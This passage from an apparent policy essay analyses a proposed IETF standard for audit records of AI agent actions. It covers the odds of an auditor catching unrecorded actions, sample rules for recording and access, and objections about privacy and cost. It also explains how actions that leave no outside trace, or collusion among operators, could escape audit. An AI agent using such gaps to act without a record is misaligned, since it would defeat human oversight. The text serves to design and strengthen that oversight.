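- The auditor chooses at random from far more than 100 actions, and the operator can't predict the choice.
- The auditor recognises every gap, even when two companies use different names or clocks.

The first assumption is the least realistic. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and fails to record 200. If 100 of those 200 left no outside trace, perhaps because the agent only read a private file, the auditor's list has 9,900 actions with 100 gaps, and the chance of finding a gap falls to about 64 percent. If none of the 200 left an outside trace, the chance is zero. An operator with something to hide would try to hide that kind of action.

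Auditors also need much larger samples to find rare gaps. If an agent fails to record one action in 1,000, an auditor who checks 100 actions has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a gap, and would need to check roughly 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Even with full outside evidence, finding no gaps in 100 checks is compatible with a gap rate of up to about 3 percent.

### Sample requirements

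The proposed AUDIT charter leaves out policy, so it would exclude many of the decisions that determine whether these records protect anyone. That limit is sensible for the IETF as long as someone else makes those decisions. The IETF could define the record format, while a separate safety profile, written under a regulator's authority, set the rules for recording and access. The seven requirements below, including their numbers, are also illustrations. Most of the requirements would belong in the profile.

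The drafters should start with the purpose, since the other rules depend on it:

> Operators must record each action in which an agent spends money, deletes data, discloses personal data or gives authority to another agent. They may use the records only to investigate errors, disputes and security incidents.

This guards against a company using a safety log to rate employees or target adverts. But the list leaves out the agent's reasoning and failed attempts, which might explain an accident. Only a contract or a law can stop people with legitimate access from using the log for anything other than its stated purpose, as with TLS inspection.

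The next decision is who may read the records and who learns about it:

> Operators must encrypt the contents of records for named readers. Each grant of access covers one investigation and ends after 30 days unless an outside reviewer renews it. Operators must tell users, and any other party an agent deals with, who can obtain access and for what purpose.

A static TLS key opened everything. Separate grants prevent that, but they are slow. If a fault involves four companies, an investigator may need four grants while the agent is still causing damage. An emergency exception would help, as long as the operator must notify the affected people afterwards.

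The default needs its own requirement:

> Recording must be on when the product ships. Users may turn it off for actions that affect only their own accounts. In an organisation, only an administrator may turn it off, and the agent must never be able to. Operators must log each change to this setting. They must delete the contents of records after 90 days unless they are needed for an investigation.

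Otherwise recording could become an optional feature that many operators leave off, as happened with authorization in MCP. The drawback is that recording creates a store of sensitive information that thieves may want. The 90-day limit reduces this risk and doesn't have to break the chain, because an entry can include a hash of its contents while the contents are stored elsewhere. The operator can then delete the contents and keep the hash. The hash should also cover a secret random number, which the operator deletes along with the contents. Without it, anyone could hash a few likely messages, such as "yes" and "no", and see which one matches.

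Outside testers need legal protection and continued access:

> A company that claims to follow the standard must promise not to sue or suspend people who try, in good faith and on their own accounts, to make its agent act without leaving a record. Testers must report a flaw privately 90 days before they publish it.

Without this promise, the company could choose everyone who looks for gaps. The promise makes work harder for the company's security staff, who have to tell testers from thieves, some of whom will claim to be testers. The group should ask for the promise when companies join, to avoid the late start that hurt EFF's covenant.

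The group should then require evidence that the format works:

> Before the group calls the standard final, two teams must implement it with separate code and different underlying models. A checking program that neither team wrote must rebuild the chain of permissions from both sets of records and find every alteration planted in them. At least one test must include a step that uses an API key.

This guards against gaps in the text that one team wouldn't notice. Suppose a user in Berlin approves a payment at 10:02 on a winter morning, and the agent pays two minutes later. One product records the approval in local time, as 10:02, and the other records the payment in universal time, as 09:04. If neither gives a time zone, the agent seems to have paid 58 minutes before it had permission.

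The last test would force the group to answer Sweeney's question. A reasonable answer would be to mark the permission for that step as "not verified" instead of leaving the step out. This testing takes time and favours companies that can afford it, so the group may have to pay a small developer to build one of the implementations.

Disagreements need a public record as well:

> Before each last call, the chairs must publish every distinct objection, the group's answer and the evidence for it. The person who objected may correct the summary.

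Critics of the pure ML-KEM decision had no such list to examine. For agent audit records, the list could begin with Fossati's point about overlap. Keeping it would take the chairs' time, particularly if a campaign sends hundreds of versions of the same complaint. Merging those complaints gives the chairs some power over how they describe their opponents' arguments, but the right to correct a summary limits that power.

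Finally, the requirements need a review date:

> The group must review the list of recorded actions and the tests every 18 months. If it misses the date, the old version stays in force, but certificates must state that the review is overdue.

At the rate METR estimates, the length of task that agents can complete doubles five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A list written for agents that book flights might miss much of what agents do by then. But every review costs money and gives companies another chance to weaken the rules. Keeping the old version in force during a review prevents companies from removing a requirement by stalling.

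### Objections to the design

The most serious objection is that audit records could expose users to surveillance. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of those instructions would reveal far more than a list of the airline websites they visited. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the identifiers an auditor needs to connect an agent's steps could also let others connect a person's activities across services. Even a record containing only a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time.

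They suggest using a different identifier for each service and replacing the list of earlier participants with an opaque code when a request leaves a company. Together with encryption and early deletion, these measures would limit what companies learn about each other's users. They would also make legitimate investigations harder, because an auditor would have to ask the first company what the code stands for. And they can't stop a government from ordering an operator to hand over the records and the keys. The draft can only partly meet this objection, so drafters should strictly limit what operators record.

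The draft can do more to reduce the burden on small developers. Storage is a minor part of it. A sample action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft takes up less than a kilobyte, so storing 10,000 a day for 90 days would take less than a gigabyte. Managing keys, answering requests for access and paying an independent auditing service would cost much more, though free software and shared services would help. Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow each agent to run its own store and exchange records with the agents it deals with, over their existing connection. This is simpler but requires more trust in the operators, so a profile might allow it for small purchases but not for access to medical records.

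A company could also give false assurance by presenting an intact chain of hashes that omits the most important action. Certificates should repeat Bu's rule that an audit record "proves only the statement it records". They should also state how many actions the auditor checked, where the outside evidence came from and which actions that evidence couldn't cover. This would prevent some misleading claims, but it can't fix records for which no independent evidence exists. If one company runs the agent, the database it edits and the audit store, outsiders have only that company's word. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design doesn't solve collusion between all the operators or a service's refusal to record what happened. The design also doesn't make the model behind the agent behave well.

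Critics can also argue that it is too early for a standard. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings in September where the OAuth group examined whether its long-standing assumptions still hold for agents that act with less human involvement. In July the IETF listed a dozen drafts related to agent protocols, one of which had already replaced another. If AUDIT settled on a delegation format now, it might have to change that format as soon as OAuth changed.

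Waiting might only move the work to another standards body. Flanagan lists ISO, the OpenID Foundation and the Linux Foundation among the others working on AI standards.

The draft can largely meet this objection by standardising less. An experimental format could define the agent, action, time and hash fields first. The delegation field would point to whatever signed permission the agent had used, in any format. Auditors would have to compare some permissions by hand until OAuth's work settled, which is slow but better than having no record of the permission.
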